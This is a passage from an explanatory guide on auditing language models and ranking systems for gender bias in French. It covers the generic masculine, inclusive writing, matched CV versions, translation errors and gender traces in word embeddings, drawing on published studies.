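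In English, "the candidate" is neutral. French usually uses the generic masculine, "le candidat", for the same purpose. In a text about one person, an auditor would also write "le candidat est motivé" (the candidate is motivated) for a man, so the neutral and male versions would be identical and there would be nothing to compare. The masculine is more plausible as a neutral wording for groups, as in "évaluez les candidats" (assess the candidates), and for job advertisements. Whether it is neutral there depends on how readers and models interpret it.

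### How people read the masculine

The best-known experiment is reported in *Generically intended, but specifically interpreted* (Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues, 2008). Participants read a sentence about a group of people, such as "The spies came out", and then decided whether a second sentence, which mentioned women or men in the group, was a sensible continuation. Someone who has pictured a group of men is more likely to reject a continuation about "one of the women".

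The researchers ran the task in English, French and German. They chose some roles that people associate with men (spies), some with women (beauticians) and some with neither strongly (singers). The French and German nouns were in the masculine plural, which, according to grammar books, can include women.

English speakers followed the stereotypes, accepting women more readily after "beauticians" and men more readily after "spies". French and German speakers accepted men more readily in every case, even after "beauticians". They presumably also knew that most beauticians are women, but the masculine noun influenced them more.

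Each of the three groups consisted of different people, so they might have differed in some other way. Sato, Gygax and Gabriel (2013), in *Gender inferences*, dealt with this by testing people who spoke both French and English. The same participants relied on stereotypes when they read "the dieticians" and favoured men when they read "les diététiciens". The shift was larger in people who were more proficient in their second language. In an audit across several languages, translating a neutral English plural literally into the French masculine can therefore add a gender cue.

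### Inclusive writing

French writers can avoid the generic masculine in several ways, known together as inclusive writing ("écriture inclusive"). They can name both sexes, as in "musiciens et musiciennes", or contract the pair with a raised dot (mid-dot), as in "musicien·nes". They can also choose words that don't vary with the person's gender, such as epicene nouns and nouns for groups.

*How Fair is Gender-Fair Language* (Xiao, Strickland and Peperkamp, 2023) measured how the form of a profession's name affects the share of women readers imagine. Each participant read a short text about a gathering of one profession, written in the masculine, the paired form or a contracted form with an ordinary full stop ("musicien.ne.s"), and then estimated the percentages of men and women present. The researchers compared these estimates with an earlier survey in which other people had estimated the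 share of women in each profession. The table shows the difference in percentage points, which is negative when participants gave a lower share of women than the survey did.

| Profession | Masculine | Paired form | Contracted form |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stereotype | −11 | −1 | −1 |
| Typically male | +7 | +19 | +19 |
| Typically female | −20 | −18 | −12 |

For professions without a stereotype, the masculine led participants to underestimate the share of women, and both inclusive forms corrected this almost exactly. The other two rows are harder to interpret. Whichever form they read, participants overestimated the share of women in typically male professions and underestimated it in typically female ones, perhaps because they avoided the ends of the scale. The survey also recorded beliefs, not actual numbers of women. Comparing the forms within a row is safer. The masculine produced the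 lowest estimate in every row, although the paired form made little difference for typically female professions.

*The masculine bias in fully gendered languages and ways to avoid it* (Kim, Angst and colleagues, 2022) tested epicene and group nouns. Participants saw a first name and a role, such as "Thomas – ingénieurs", and decided as fast as they could whether that person could belong to the group. Half saw roles in the masculine plural, and the other half saw neutral wording, such as "les spécialistes en ingénierie" (engineering specialists) instead of "ingénieurs" and "la police" instead of "policiers".

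With masculine wording, the 77 Swiss participants said yes to about 99 percent of the men's names and 94 percent of the women's. In a second experiment with 72 people from Québec, the gap was about six points. With neutral wording, it shrank to roughly one point or less in both places, and participants took no longer overall to answer. However, almost all the Swiss participants, most of them women studying psychology, guessed that the experiment was about gender stereotypes. Some may have said yes to everything to avoid looking prejudiced, so stereotypes could affect neutral wording more than these results suggest.

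Neutral wording also has practical limits. Kim and colleagues replaced "musiciens" with "l'orchestre" and "patrons" (bosses) with "la direction", but neither replacement means quite the same as the original. A group noun can't describe a single candidate. An epicene noun can, but the article before it often shows the person's gender.

### Nouns with a fixed gender

Hybrid nouns, such as "la recrue" (the recruit), avoid the problem with the article because their grammatical gender is the same for everyone. If that gender still affects readers, an auditor has to choose these nouns carefully too.

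Storme and Delaloye Saillen's *Effects of grammatical gender on gender inferences* compared 14 masculine hybrid nouns with 14 feminine ones of similar meaning. One pair was "un talent de la chanson" and "une vedette de la chanson", both meaning roughly a star singer. Participants rated whether each sentence was about a man or a woman, from 1 (certainly a man) through a midpoint of 4 to 7 (certainly a woman). "Talent" scored 3.5 in each of two studies, and "vedette" scored 4.5 and 4.3.

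Across all the pairs, masculine nouns suggested a man, while feminine nouns were close to neutral. The overall effect was uncertain in the first study, which had 100 participants, probably because the two fixed lists of nouns happened to differ. It was clear in the second study, which gave each of 60 participants a random selection of nouns.

The asymmetry is less certain than the effect. Many of the nouns describe famous or highly respected people, and readers may expect such people to be men. That expectation could have cancelled out any tendency of the feminine nouns to make readers think of women. Individual nouns also differed a lot. "Ma petite crème", an affectionate name for a child, scored above 5, and the two words for a dead body had almost the same score.

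"Personne" (person, feminine) scored 4.0 and 3.6 in the two studies, compared with 2.4 and 2.8 for "individu" (individual, masculine). For auditors, "la personne" is therefore a much better neutral noun than "l'individu", even though the article in "l'individu" shows no gender.

### The masculine as a convention

Defenders of the generic masculine can reply that every French speaker learns it as a convention. One man in a group is enough to make the noun masculine, so readers can't tell from "les candidats" how many of the candidates are women. The linguist Roman Jakobson gave this view a theoretical basis by treating the masculine as the gender that leaves a person's sex unspecified. On this account, readers infer that the writer probably meant men only because a writer who meant women could have written "les candidates".

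Several results support part of this defence. *The masculine form in grammatically gendered languages and its multiple interpretations* (Gygax, Sato and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments in which French speakers decided whether a relative, such as a sister or brother, could belong to a group such as "musiciens". In one, participants said yes 59 percent of the time for female relatives and 95 percent for male ones. They accepted women more often than not, so the generic meaning was available to them. When the experiment also included feminine nouns, acceptance of female relatives fell to 48 percent, as the comparison account predicts.

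In another experiment, the researchers reminded participants halfway through that the masculine can include women. Acceptance of female relatives then rose from 58 to 95 percent. But participants still took longer to accept a woman than a man, so the reminder changed their answers without making the generic meaning come to mind as easily as the male one.

Hybrid nouns such as "talent" are a problem for the comparison account, because the writer had no feminine form to choose, yet readers still tend to think of a man. In their 2021 review, Gygax and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on frequency. Children learn that the masculine refers to boys and men before they learn its generic use, and in the singular it usually refers to a particular man. Each such use strengthens the link between the form and men. Training could strengthen the same link in a language model.

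"Les candidats" is a grammatically correct way to refer to a mixed group, but it is not neutral in practice, because many readers will picture more men than they would with another form. An auditor needs to know about this effect, which cannot be determined from grammar rules.

### How models read the masculine

Ducel, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *L'écriture inclusive dans les invites des modèles de langue*, tested whether language models treat the masculine as generic. They adapted a task from experiments with people, asking models to name celebrities with prompts such as "Citer 5 noms d'auteurs" (name five authors). If a model treats "auteurs" as including women, it should name about as many women as when the prompt mentions "auteurs et autrices".

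The researchers used 49 roles, ranging from footballers to ballet dancers, and wrote each one in six plural forms. They combined these with three verbs and ran every prompt ten times on each of five models:

49 roles × 6 forms × 3 verbs × 10 runs × 5 models = 44,100 texts

A program then picked out the names, and the researchers looked up each person's gender in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. In a sample they checked by hand, the gender was right 96 percent of the time. The table shows the percentage of names that belonged to men.

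| Form in the prompt | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 2 | Mistral | CroissantLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine: auteurs | 85 | 90 | 80 | 88 | 85 |
| Pair, masculine first: auteurs et autrices | 67 | 72 | 65 | 69 | 69 |
| Pair, feminine first: autrices et auteurs | 60 | 63 | 49 | 59 | 51 |
| Mid-dot: auteur·rices | 63 | 58 | 68 | 19 | 79 |
| Mid-dot with x: auteur·rice·x·s | 68 | 71 | 74 | 33 | 81 |
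| Feminine: autrices | 13 | 36 | 18 | 18 | 11 |

Every model named mostly men after a masculine prompt and mostly women after a feminine one. Replacing the masculine form with both forms, masculine first, lowered the share of men by 15 to 19 points. Masculine prompts produced the most men and feminine prompts the fewest, whether people associate the role with men, women or neither.

Putting the feminine first, as in "autrices et auteurs" rather than "auteurs et autrices", lowered the men's share by another 6 to 19 points, even though the two phrases mean the same thing. The effect was largest for typically male roles, and according to Ducel and colleagues it was much larger than in people. An auditor who uses paired forms should therefore try both orders.

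The mid-dot forms had no consistent effect. Mistral responded to "auteur·rices" almost as if it were feminine, and CroissantLLM, a French-English model, responded almost as if it were masculine. Ducel and colleagues hypothesize that the difference may come from how the models split words into tokens. CroissantLLM keeps the masculine noun "auteur" whole and splits off the ending, while Mistral breaks the noun into "aut" and "eur". Some writers add an x to include non-binary people, but it did not significantly increase the share of non-binary celebrities, who made up less than 1 percent of the names under every form.

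Stereotypes also had an effect, with the models naming more men for roles that people associate more strongly with men. This differs from the 2008 experiment by Gygax and colleagues, in which French readers favoured men to a similar degree for every role. However, the two tasks aren't equivalent, because most famous footballers are men and a model that names footballers will reflect that.

Ducel and colleagues conclude that the masculine isn't generic for these models. Their results are strong evidence that the form of the noun changes the answer, but weaker evidence about which form is neutral. A model may treat "auteurs et autrices" as a request to include women, in which case the paired form would raise their share above what a neutral prompt would produce. Role nouns with one form for both genders, such as "artistes", could have provided a neutral comparison, but the researchers left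 them out because they needed nouns that change form. Either way, an auditor can't replace the masculine with the paired form and expect the same result.

The study has other limits:

- The models are small, with seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) or fewer, and the researchers selected them in March 2025. Today's leading models may respond differently.
- The analysis excluded 20 percent of the names because they were missing, unreadable or impossible to match to a gender. Feminine prompts and prompts with an x produced the fewest celebrity names, so the exclusions probably affected some forms more than others.
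- Wikipedia's biographies over-represent men, so the database may have missed more women than men.
- Naming celebrities is a different task from assessing a CV, and all the prompts were in the plural.

The last point could make the noun a stronger or weaker cue. A singular masculine noun more often refers to an actual man, which should strengthen the cue. But a CV contains much more information than a five-word prompt, which could make one noun less important.

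### How models write the masculine

To study which forms models choose themselves, Doyen and Todirascu (2025), in *Man Made Language Models*, gave 10,000 French instructions to six models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. They had first removed instructions containing people's names or masculine nouns for people, which a model might have copied. About 39.5 percent of all replies contained a generic masculine, as did 73.1 percent of replies with at least one noun for people. The models rarely used inclusive forms unprompted.

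Doyen and Todirascu count each of these masculine forms as biased because of the experiments with human readers. Their figures measure how often models follow the convention, but not whether a model that writes "les étudiants" treats the students as men. The two studies are compatible because a model can write the masculine for everyone, as most French texts do, and still respond to a masculine prompt mainly with men. A masculine form in a model's output is therefore weak evidence that the model has inferred that the person is a man, which also complicates tests of generated cover letters.

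### Choosing a neutral baseline

For a single person, the best baseline is usually a rewording that avoids choosing between masculine and feminine. "Évaluez cette candidature" (assess this application) can replace "évaluez ce candidat" without loss of meaning, and "la personne" can replace "le candidat" in most sentences. For groups, *GeNRe* (2025) describes a system that rewrites French masculine nouns as collective nouns. The auditor still has to check the result, since "l'orchestre" won't fit every group of musicians.

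Rewording a text to remove grammatical gender doesn't remove the stereotype. English readers in the 2008 experiment had no grammatical gender to go by, and they still expected beauticians to be women. In an experiment by Célia Richy and Heather Burnett, which Kim and colleagues describe, French readers did the same when the grammar showed no gender. A neutral text about a nurse may therefore still produce results close to those for a woman. This is useful information about the model, but it means the neutral baseline won't always lie halfway between the two gendered versions.

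Mid-dot forms are also politically controversial in France. The Académie française warned that inclusive writing put the language in mortal danger. In 2017 the prime minister recommended against using it in official texts, and in 2021 the education minister ordered schools not to teach the mid-dot. Xiao and colleagues note that it has spread anyway, including to the brochures of most Parisian universities. A model could associate a CV full of mid-dots with a young, university-educated or left-wing writer, and the auditor would then be measuring its response to those traits as well as to gender.

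French job advertisements often keep the masculine title and add "H/F" (for "homme/femme", man or woman). This wording is realistic, but none of the experiments above tested it. The plain masculine can also be justified as realistic. An auditor who wants to know how a system handles ordinary French advertisements should use them as employers write them, and report the wording as masculine rather than neutral.

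The auditor can use the recognition test for names to check whichever form they choose as the baseline. If the auditor asks for the gender of the person in the baseline text and most of the model's answers are "man", the baseline isn't neutral for that model. The auditor can also repeat part of the audit with a second baseline. If the conclusion changes, it depends partly on the wording.

| Baseline | Example | What it costs in an audit |
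|---|---|---|
| Masculine | le candidat; les candidats | Identical to the man's version in the singular. In the plural, it suggests men to readers and to the small models tested so far. |
| Paired form | les candidates et les candidats | Makes texts longer. The order affects the result, so the auditor needs both orders. A model may take it as a request to include women. |
| Mid-dot form | les candidat·es | Its effect varies widely between models. It is rare in CVs and may suggest the writer's age or politics. |
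| Epicene rewording | la personne; cette candidature; les spécialistes | Takes the most work and can change the meaning. Stereotypes about the job remain. It worked well with human readers, but Ducel and colleagues did not test it on models. |

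## Writing matched versions of a text in French and other languages

Once the auditor has chosen names and a neutral baseline, the next job is to write the texts. In English, a matched pair can differ in a single word. Take this profile, in the style of a recruiter's notes:

> Sophie Martin has a degree in accounting. Joined Delmas as an accountant and became finance director six years later. Described by colleagues as thorough and efficient. Motivated and available from September.

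Replacing "Sophie" with "Nicolas" turns the profile into one of a man, and the other 30 words stay the same. The notes leave out "she" and "he", so no pronouns need to change.

### Counting the words that change

In French, leaving out the pronouns doesn't help much. The words in bold differ between the two versions.

| Woman's version | Man's version | Words that differ |
|---|---|---|
| **Sophie** Martin est **diplômée** en comptabilité. | **Nicolas** Martin est **diplômé** en comptabilité. | 2 |
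| **Entrée** chez Delmas comme comptable, **devenue** **directrice** **financière** six ans plus tard. | **Entré** chez Delmas comme comptable, **devenu** **directeur** **financier** six ans plus tard. | 4 |
| **Décrite** par ses collègues comme **rigoureuse** et efficace. | **Décrit** par ses collègues comme **rigoureux** et efficace. | 2 |
| **Motivée** et disponible dès septembre. | **Motivé** et disponible dès septembre. | 1 |

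Nine of the 31 words differ: the name, five participles, two adjectives and a job title. "Comptable", "efficace" and "disponible" have the same form for women and men.

The number of gendered words varies among languages with grammatical gender. An Italian translation also has eight besides the name, including "laureata" (graduate) and "direttrice finanziaria". A German one has only two, the job titles "Buchhalterin" and "Finanzdirektorin", because German adjectives and participles take gender endings only before a noun. In Finnish, only the name changes. Reporting these counts shows readers how much more gender information the model received in one language than in another.

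### When only the name changes

If the auditor changes only the name in the man's French version, the text begins "Sophie Martin est diplômé en comptabilité", and seven more masculine forms follow. A model could read this as a profile of a man with an unusual name, or as a profile of a woman by someone who writes poor French. If the score falls, the bad grammar may be the cause. That would be an instrument effect, a change in a result caused by how the auditor asks the question rather than by the person described.

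Published tests contain this kind of mismatch too. *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) prints one test item in four languages. The English versions are "Greg was a successful marijuana entrepreneur" and the same sentence with "Cynthia". In German, the woman's version is "Magdalena war ein erfolgreicher Entrepreneur", with a masculine article, adjective and noun. The German also omits marijuana, which is part of the stereotype. The French version avoids the agreement problem by using "menait avec succès son commerce de stupéfiants" (successfully ran a drug business), in which no word changes with the person's gender.

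### Separating the name from the grammar

Changing all nine words produces correct French, but if the woman's version then scores lower, the auditor can't tell whether the model reacted to the name or to the grammar. An employer who deletes names from CVs solves the problem only if the model reacts to names, because the other eight words still indicate the applicant's gender.

A two-by-two design can separate the effect of the name from the effect of the grammatical forms. The auditor writes four versions, combining each name with each set of forms. The scores below are invented, and each represents an average out of ten over many profiles.

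| Name | Feminine grammar | Masculine grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Sophie | 7.0 (SF) | 6.7 (SM) |
| Nicolas | 6.8 (NF) | 7.3 (NM) |

The name effect is the average difference between Sophie and Nicolas when the grammar stays the same:

name effect = ½ × [(SF − NF) + (SM − NM)] = ½ × [0.2 − 0.6] = −0.2

The grammar effect is the average difference between feminine and masculine forms when the name stays the same:

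grammar effect = ½ × [(SF − SM) + (NF − NM)] = ½ × [0.3 − 0.5] = −0.1

The interaction measures how far the effect of the name depends on the grammar:

interaction = (SF − NF) − (SM − NM) = 0.2 − (−0.6) = 0.8

The name and grammar effects always add up to the disparity between the two correct versions, which is 7.0 − 7.3 = −0.3 in this example. About two thirds of that seems to come from the name. The large interaction is a reason for caution, though, because both names score higher with matching grammar, as they would if the model deducted marks for faulty French.

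### How far to trust the mismatched versions

If the model deducts the same amount from both mismatched versions, the name and grammar effects are still correct. The formula for each effect adds one mismatched score and subtracts the other, so the deductions cancel. Only the interaction changes, because its formula subtracts both mismatched scores.

Unequal deductions are a bigger problem. "Sophie est diplômé" lacks a silent -e and could pass for a typo, but "Nicolas ... directrice financière" is hard to overlook. Suppose the model deducts 0.2 points from Sophie's mismatched version and 0.6 from Nicolas's. Adding these points back gives 6.9 and 7.4. The name effect is then −0.4, the grammar effect is +0.1 and the interaction is zero. The grammar effect has changed sign, and the four original scores can't show which account is right.

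An epicene version of the profile helps, because it is correct French with either name:

> Sophie Martin a un diplôme de comptabilité. A rejoint Delmas comme comptable, puis a pris la direction financière six ans plus tard. Ses collègues soulignent sa rigueur et son efficacité. Grande motivation, disponibilité dès septembre.

The rewording uses verbs that take "avoir" instead of "être", names the department instead of the job title, and turns adjectives into nouns ("sa rigueur" for "rigoureuse"). The feminine "grande" agrees with "motivation" rather than with the person. The woman's and man's versions now differ only in the name. If Sophie scores 6.8 and Nicolas 7.2, the name effect is −0.4. This supports the account with unequal deductions but doesn't prove it, since a name could also matter more when it is the only cue.

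The auditor should compare the two epicene versions with each other and be careful about comparing them with the gendered ones. "A pris la direction financière" (took charge of finance) sounds a little more active than "devenue directrice financière" (became finance director), and a model could rate it higher for that reason.

Three further checks are cheap:

- An epicene name such as Camille gives a grammar effect without any contradiction.
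- A version with agreement errors unrelated to the person, such as "six an" for "six ans", shows roughly how much the model deducts for poor French.
- The recognition test used for names also works on mismatched profiles. If the model says that "Sophie ... diplômé" is a man, the eight masculine forms have outweighed the name, and the cell no longer describes a woman.

Job titles are a partial exception, because some women prefer the masculine title. "Sophie Martin ... devenue directeur financier" is therefore plausible, and an auditor can change the title alone, keeping every other form feminine, to learn how the model treats a woman who calls herself "directeur". There is no equivalent test for Nicolas, because "directrice" is not a plausible title for a man.

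A disparity should be measured by comparing the two correct versions, because they resemble the texts a deployed system will receive. The mismatched versions are best used to explain the disparity.

### How translation adds gender

Many audits are first written in English, and translating them into French can add gender that the English lacked. If an English profile uses "Candidate 12" instead of the name Sophie, it shows no gender, but a translator who keeps the sentence structure still has to choose between "diplômé" and "diplômée".

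This can also spoil an audit of origin. Suppose an auditor compares "S. Martin" with "S. Benali" and has a program translate the two profiles separately. If the program puts one in the feminine and the other in the masculine, the pair differs in gender as well as origin.

In *FairTranslate*, Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre (2025) measured how language models make this choice. They wrote 13 sentences for each of 62 occupations, in feminine, masculine and inclusive versions, which gives 2,418 English-French pairs. Some of the English sentences have no gender cue, some have a pronoun near the job title, and some reveal the person's gender only much later. They then had four open models translate the English sentences: Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion).

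They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many words and short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. The table shows averages over the four models.

| English sentence | Feminine reference | Masculine reference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gender cue | 38.5 | 43.3 | 4.8 |
| Cue near the job title | 45.0 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| Cue much later | 52.0 | 53.2 | 1.2 |

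In the first row, the English is identical for women and men, so the gap shows that the models tended to use the masculine. The second row is more worrying because the models' output still matched the masculine reference better even though the English revealed the person's gender. The small gap in the third row is probably misleading. Those French sentences average 49 words, compared with 22 in the second row, so a wrong job title lowers the score by less.

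BLEU also treats a gender error the same as a harmless synonym, since both are words that don't match. Jourdan and colleagues used a second measure, COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. It captures meaning better but can miss a wrong gender. On COMET, masculine translations scored 89.7 on average and feminine ones 88.6, but these averages don't measure how many women were translated as men.

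The researchers therefore also looked at the job titles directly. The models mostly used the masculine form, whatever gender the English sentence indicated. Telling the models to translate without gender bias, or explaining French inclusive forms to them, didn't reliably help. With Mistral and Llama 3.3, such prompts lowered the share of feminine titles. Inclusive forms were rarer than feminine ones, appearing in at most 86 of the 806 translations that called for one.

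The models also often translated singular "they" in profiles as a plural, so the translation described several candidates instead of one. Gemma 2 did this more than 80 percent of the time when "they" came long after the job title.

Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, a fairness evaluation of eight models in nine areas of use, measured something different. Their translation test contains sentences in which the person's gender fits the stereotype of the job and others in which it doesn't, such as a male nurse and a female engineer. The bias score is the difference in accuracy:

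bias = share of stereotypical sentences with the correct gender − share of counter-stereotypical sentences with the correct gender

A model that is right for 90 percent of the stereotypical sentences and 70 percent of the others has a score of 0.20.

| Model | Bias score for French |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.153 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.227 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.233 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.283 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 0.295 |
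| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.319 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 0.419 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.472 |

Even the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 15 percentage points more often when the person fitted the stereotype.

But a low bias score doesn't guarantee accurate translation. If women and men are equally common in both groups of sentences, a translator that always writes the masculine gets half of each group right, and its bias score is zero. The smallest Llama's fairly low score may be partly due to getting many sentences wrong in both groups. *HALF* measures reliance on stereotypes, while *FairTranslate* is better at revealing a general preference for the masculine, so an auditor needs both kinds of test.

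The models in these two studies date from 2023 to 2025, and current ones may well do better. An auditor who uses machine translation should measure its errors on the audit's own texts by translating a sample and counting the words with the wrong gender. The worked profile has eight places to check.

Writing the French first is often the easier way to avoid the problem, because the auditor then has to decide the gender of every gendered word, and most of those decisions are not visible in an English draft. Jourdan and colleagues built their dataset this way. They drafted French sentences with the help of GPT-4o and another OpenAI model, changed only the job title and the words that agree with it, and then had GPT-4o translate the results into English. People checked each stage.

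### Word lists that don't survive translation

Writing hundreds of pairs of texts by hand is slow, so researchers often edit the texts automatically, as was done for a benchmark of freelancer profiles. A simple program can look up each word in a list of word pairs, such as "he" and "she", and replace it with its partner. This works fairly well in English, but translating the list is far from enough for French.

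Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, compiled such lists for English, French, German and Dutch. They wanted to reduce bias in mBERT, an older multilingual model, partly by training it on Wikipedia sentences with the gendered words swapped. They translated an English list and then asked a native speaker to suggest pairs that English lacks. The result is richer than a plain translation. It has both "entrepreneuse" and "entrepreneure", for example. But it also has several faults:

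- It contains the English pair "brother, sister" as well as "frère, soeur".
- It spells the words for grandparents "grand-pêre" and "grand-mêre", with the wrong accent, so a program looking for exact matches would miss "grand-père" and "grand-mère".
- It pairs "lui" with "elle", which doesn't work when "lui" is an indirect object. Swapping it in "je lui ai écrit" (I wrote to him or her) gives "je elle ai écrit", which is not French.
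- It pairs "femme" with both "homme" (man) and "mari" (husband), and "fille" with both "garçon" (boy) and "fils" (son), although the researchers tried to leave out words with several meanings. A program can't know which partner to choose.

Peng and colleagues reused the list two years later for a method that removes bias from a newer model's internal representations. The French list in their appendix still contains "brother, sister" and the misspelled words for grandparents.

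These faults matter less for reducing bias than they would for an audit, because a few bad pairs have little influence on a method that draws on thousands of sentences. Reusens and colleagues acknowledge that their lists are incomplete. They found that French was the least effective language to debias with when they tested the model in English, French or German. They suspect grammatical gender played a part, but German has it too and was the most effective for two of those three test languages. The quality of the French list may also explain the result, but the experiment can't confirm or exclude this.

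The list would not work for writing matched pairs. It contains none of the nine words that change in the worked profile, so the program would leave Sophie's version unchanged. It does contain "employée", so the program would turn "La nouvelle employée est arrivée lundi" into "La nouvelle employé est arrivée lundi", with one masculine word and three feminine ones. A longer list wouldn't solve this, because a program has to know which adjectives and participles refer to the person. In "devenue directrice d'une société connue" (who became director of a well-known company), "devenue" must change for a man, but "connue" must not, because it describes the company.

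A current language model can make most of these changes correctly if asked to rewrite the whole text for a man. It may also improve the style or add a detail, so its output needs the same checks as a translation.

### Having native speakers check the texts

Reusens and colleagues asked their native speaker what was missing from the list, but nobody seems to have noticed the English words already on it. Reviewers need to read the finished material with specific questions to answer.

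*French CrowS-Pairs* (Névéol, Dupont and colleagues, 2022) adapts an American collection of stereotyped sentences, the source of the item about Greg and Cynthia. According to the project page, the researchers first corrected known problems in the English, then translated it, and finally collected new stereotypes from French speakers. An auditor can follow the same order by correcting the English profile before anyone translates it, then adding some profiles originally written in French.

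At least two native speakers who didn't write the texts should then check them. They should come from the country or region the audit is about, because job titles differ between France, Belgium and Québec.

1. Give each reviewer one version, without the English or the other version. Ask who the person is and which words show it. For Sophie's profile, they should find all nine. For the epicene profile, they should find only the name.
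2. Ask how natural the text sounds and whether it resembles a real profile. If the woman's version sounds less natural than the man's, perhaps because of an uncommon feminine title, choose another job.
3. Have a program list every word that differs between the two versions. Reviewers then confirm that each difference is necessary and that no necessary one is missing.
4. Compare the French with the English for meaning. Reviewers should look for lost details, like the missing marijuana in the German sentence, and for words that are stronger or weaker than the original.
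5. Check the mismatched versions separately. They should contain the intended contradictions and no other errors. Tell the reviewers this in advance, or they will helpfully correct them.
6. If a word list or a program produced the texts, convert a sample from woman to man and back again. Any text that doesn't return to its original form contains an ambiguous word or a faulty rule.
7. Where reviewers disagree about a word, replace it. Finish all corrections before running the audit, and publish every version along with the scores, so that other French speakers can find the mistakes that remain.

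## Testing systems that search for and rank candidates

For many candidates, the first system to process their CV is a search engine that picks a shortlist from thousands of profiles. Recruiters may never see a candidate who doesn't make the shortlist, so after checking the matched texts, the auditor should measure each candidate's place in the ranking.

### How a search system ranks profiles

*Skill matching at scale* (Jouanneau, Palyart and Jouffroy, 2024) describes the search system of Malt, a platform with more than 700,000 registered freelancers. One network turns each freelancer's profile into an embedding, and another does the same for each client's project description. The system retrieves the profiles whose embeddings are closest to the project's. Training on past recommendations moved a project's embedding closer to those of freelancers who had replied that they were interested,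 and away from those of freelancers who lacked the skills.

Job titles have a lot of influence in this system because it averages the embeddings of the words within each section of a profile, then averages the sections. In a profile with a three-word title and a 150-word description, each word of the title counts 50 times as much as each word of the description. The feminine ending in a title like "développeuse web" (web developer) has more weight than a participle further down.

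A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. It is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

similarity = Σ qᵢpᵢ / (√Σqᵢ² × √Σpᵢ²)

where qᵢ and pᵢ are the numbers in the embeddings of the job advertisement and the profile. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, few of which have a clear meaning. The invented example below uses three, for programming, design and grammatical gender. The third is positive for masculine forms and negative for feminine ones. The advertisement asks for "un développeur" and has the embedding (4, 2, 1).

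| Profile | Embedding | Similarity to the advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A as "développeur" | (4, 3, 1) | 0.984 |
| Candidate B | (4, 1, 1) | 0.977 |
| Candidate C | (3, 3, 1) | 0.951 |
| Candidate A as "développeuse" | (4, 3, −1) | 0.899 |
| Candidate D | (2, 3, 0) | 0.847 |

Candidate A ranks first as "développeur" but third, behind B and C, as "développeuse", although the numbers for programming and design are the same. The wording of the advertisement also matters, because both versions of A would have a similarity of 0.965 to a neutral advertisement, (4, 2, 0).

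### Why grammar leaves a trace in embeddings

Early word embeddings gave each word one fixed list of numbers, which a program learned from the words that appeared near it. In Italian, "viaggio" (journey) is masculine and often appears near masculine forms such as "lungo" (long), while "gita" (trip) is feminine and appears near "lunga". The two nouns mean nearly the same thing but appear near different words, so their embeddings are further apart than those of "journey" and "trip".

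*How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg, 2019) measured this effect with 529 pairs of nouns for inanimate things. It compared the average similarity of same-gender and different-gender pairs. Since same-gender pairs might happen to be closer in meaning, it repeated the calculation with the English translations.

| Language | Same gender | Different gender | Gap |
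|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.442 | 0.385 | 0.057 |
| English, pairs sorted by Italian gender | 0.424 | 0.415 | 0.009 |
| German | 0.491 | 0.415 | 0.076 |
| English, pairs sorted by German gender | 0.446 | 0.403 | 0.043 |

Grammatical gender can't explain the English gaps, so only the excess counts, which is 0.048 for Italian and 0.033 for German.

The trace of grammatical gender also overlaps with the difference between women and men. Subtracting the embedding of "lei" (she) from that of "lui" (he) gives a direction that runs from women to men. On this scale, "secolo" (century, masculine) scored 0.073 and "zuppa" (soup, feminine) scored −0.079. In English embeddings, "manager" scored 0.06 and "nurse" −0.10. Scores from two sets of embeddings are only roughly comparable, but "zuppa" appears to lean towards women almost as far as "nurse" does. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical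 gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) likewise found that grammatical gender had a larger effect than stereotypes about topics.

Gonen and colleagues then tried to remove the trace with a standard method, which subtracts from each word's embedding the part that lies along the he–she direction. Every object then scored zero on that direction, but the Italian gap only fell from 0.057 to 0.049, which suggests that many of the numbers in an embedding contain some information about gender. Changing the training text worked much better. When the researchers put the words around each Italian noun into the feminine, 92 percent of the excess gap disappeared. In German, replacing the surrounding words with their dictionary forms removed all of it. These results are good evidence that agreement causes the trace. However, changing the text took careful work on each language, and a simpler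 version of the Italian method removed only 35 percent.

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019) tested French and Spanish in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*. They estimated two directions. The semantic direction separates women from men and comes from word pairs such as "woman" and "man". The grammatical direction separates about 3,000 common masculine nouns from about 3,000 feminine ones. The grammatical direction predicted the gender of nouns with 92 percent accuracy in Spanish and 83 percent in French.

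The grammatical direction and the direction that separates women from men had a cosine similarity of 0.389, or an angle of about 67 degrees. Unrelated directions would be at 90 degrees. Moving a word along the grammatical direction therefore also moves it some way along the other.

Zhou and colleagues subtracted this overlap. In Spanish, most words for objects were then close to neutral on the semantic direction, as they should be, but feminine job titles were further from neutral than masculine ones. The feminine titles were also further from their English equivalents. For example, "lawyer" was closer to "abogado" than to "abogada".

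To measure the consequences, the researchers had the embeddings complete analogies. For example, given "good", "doctor" and the Spanish feminine "buena" (good), the correct answer is "doctora". The score is the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank, so it is 1 if that answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Across 161 French adjective-occupation pairs, the masculine forms scored 0.65 and the feminine forms 0.17. The most effective correction raised the feminine score to only 0.31.

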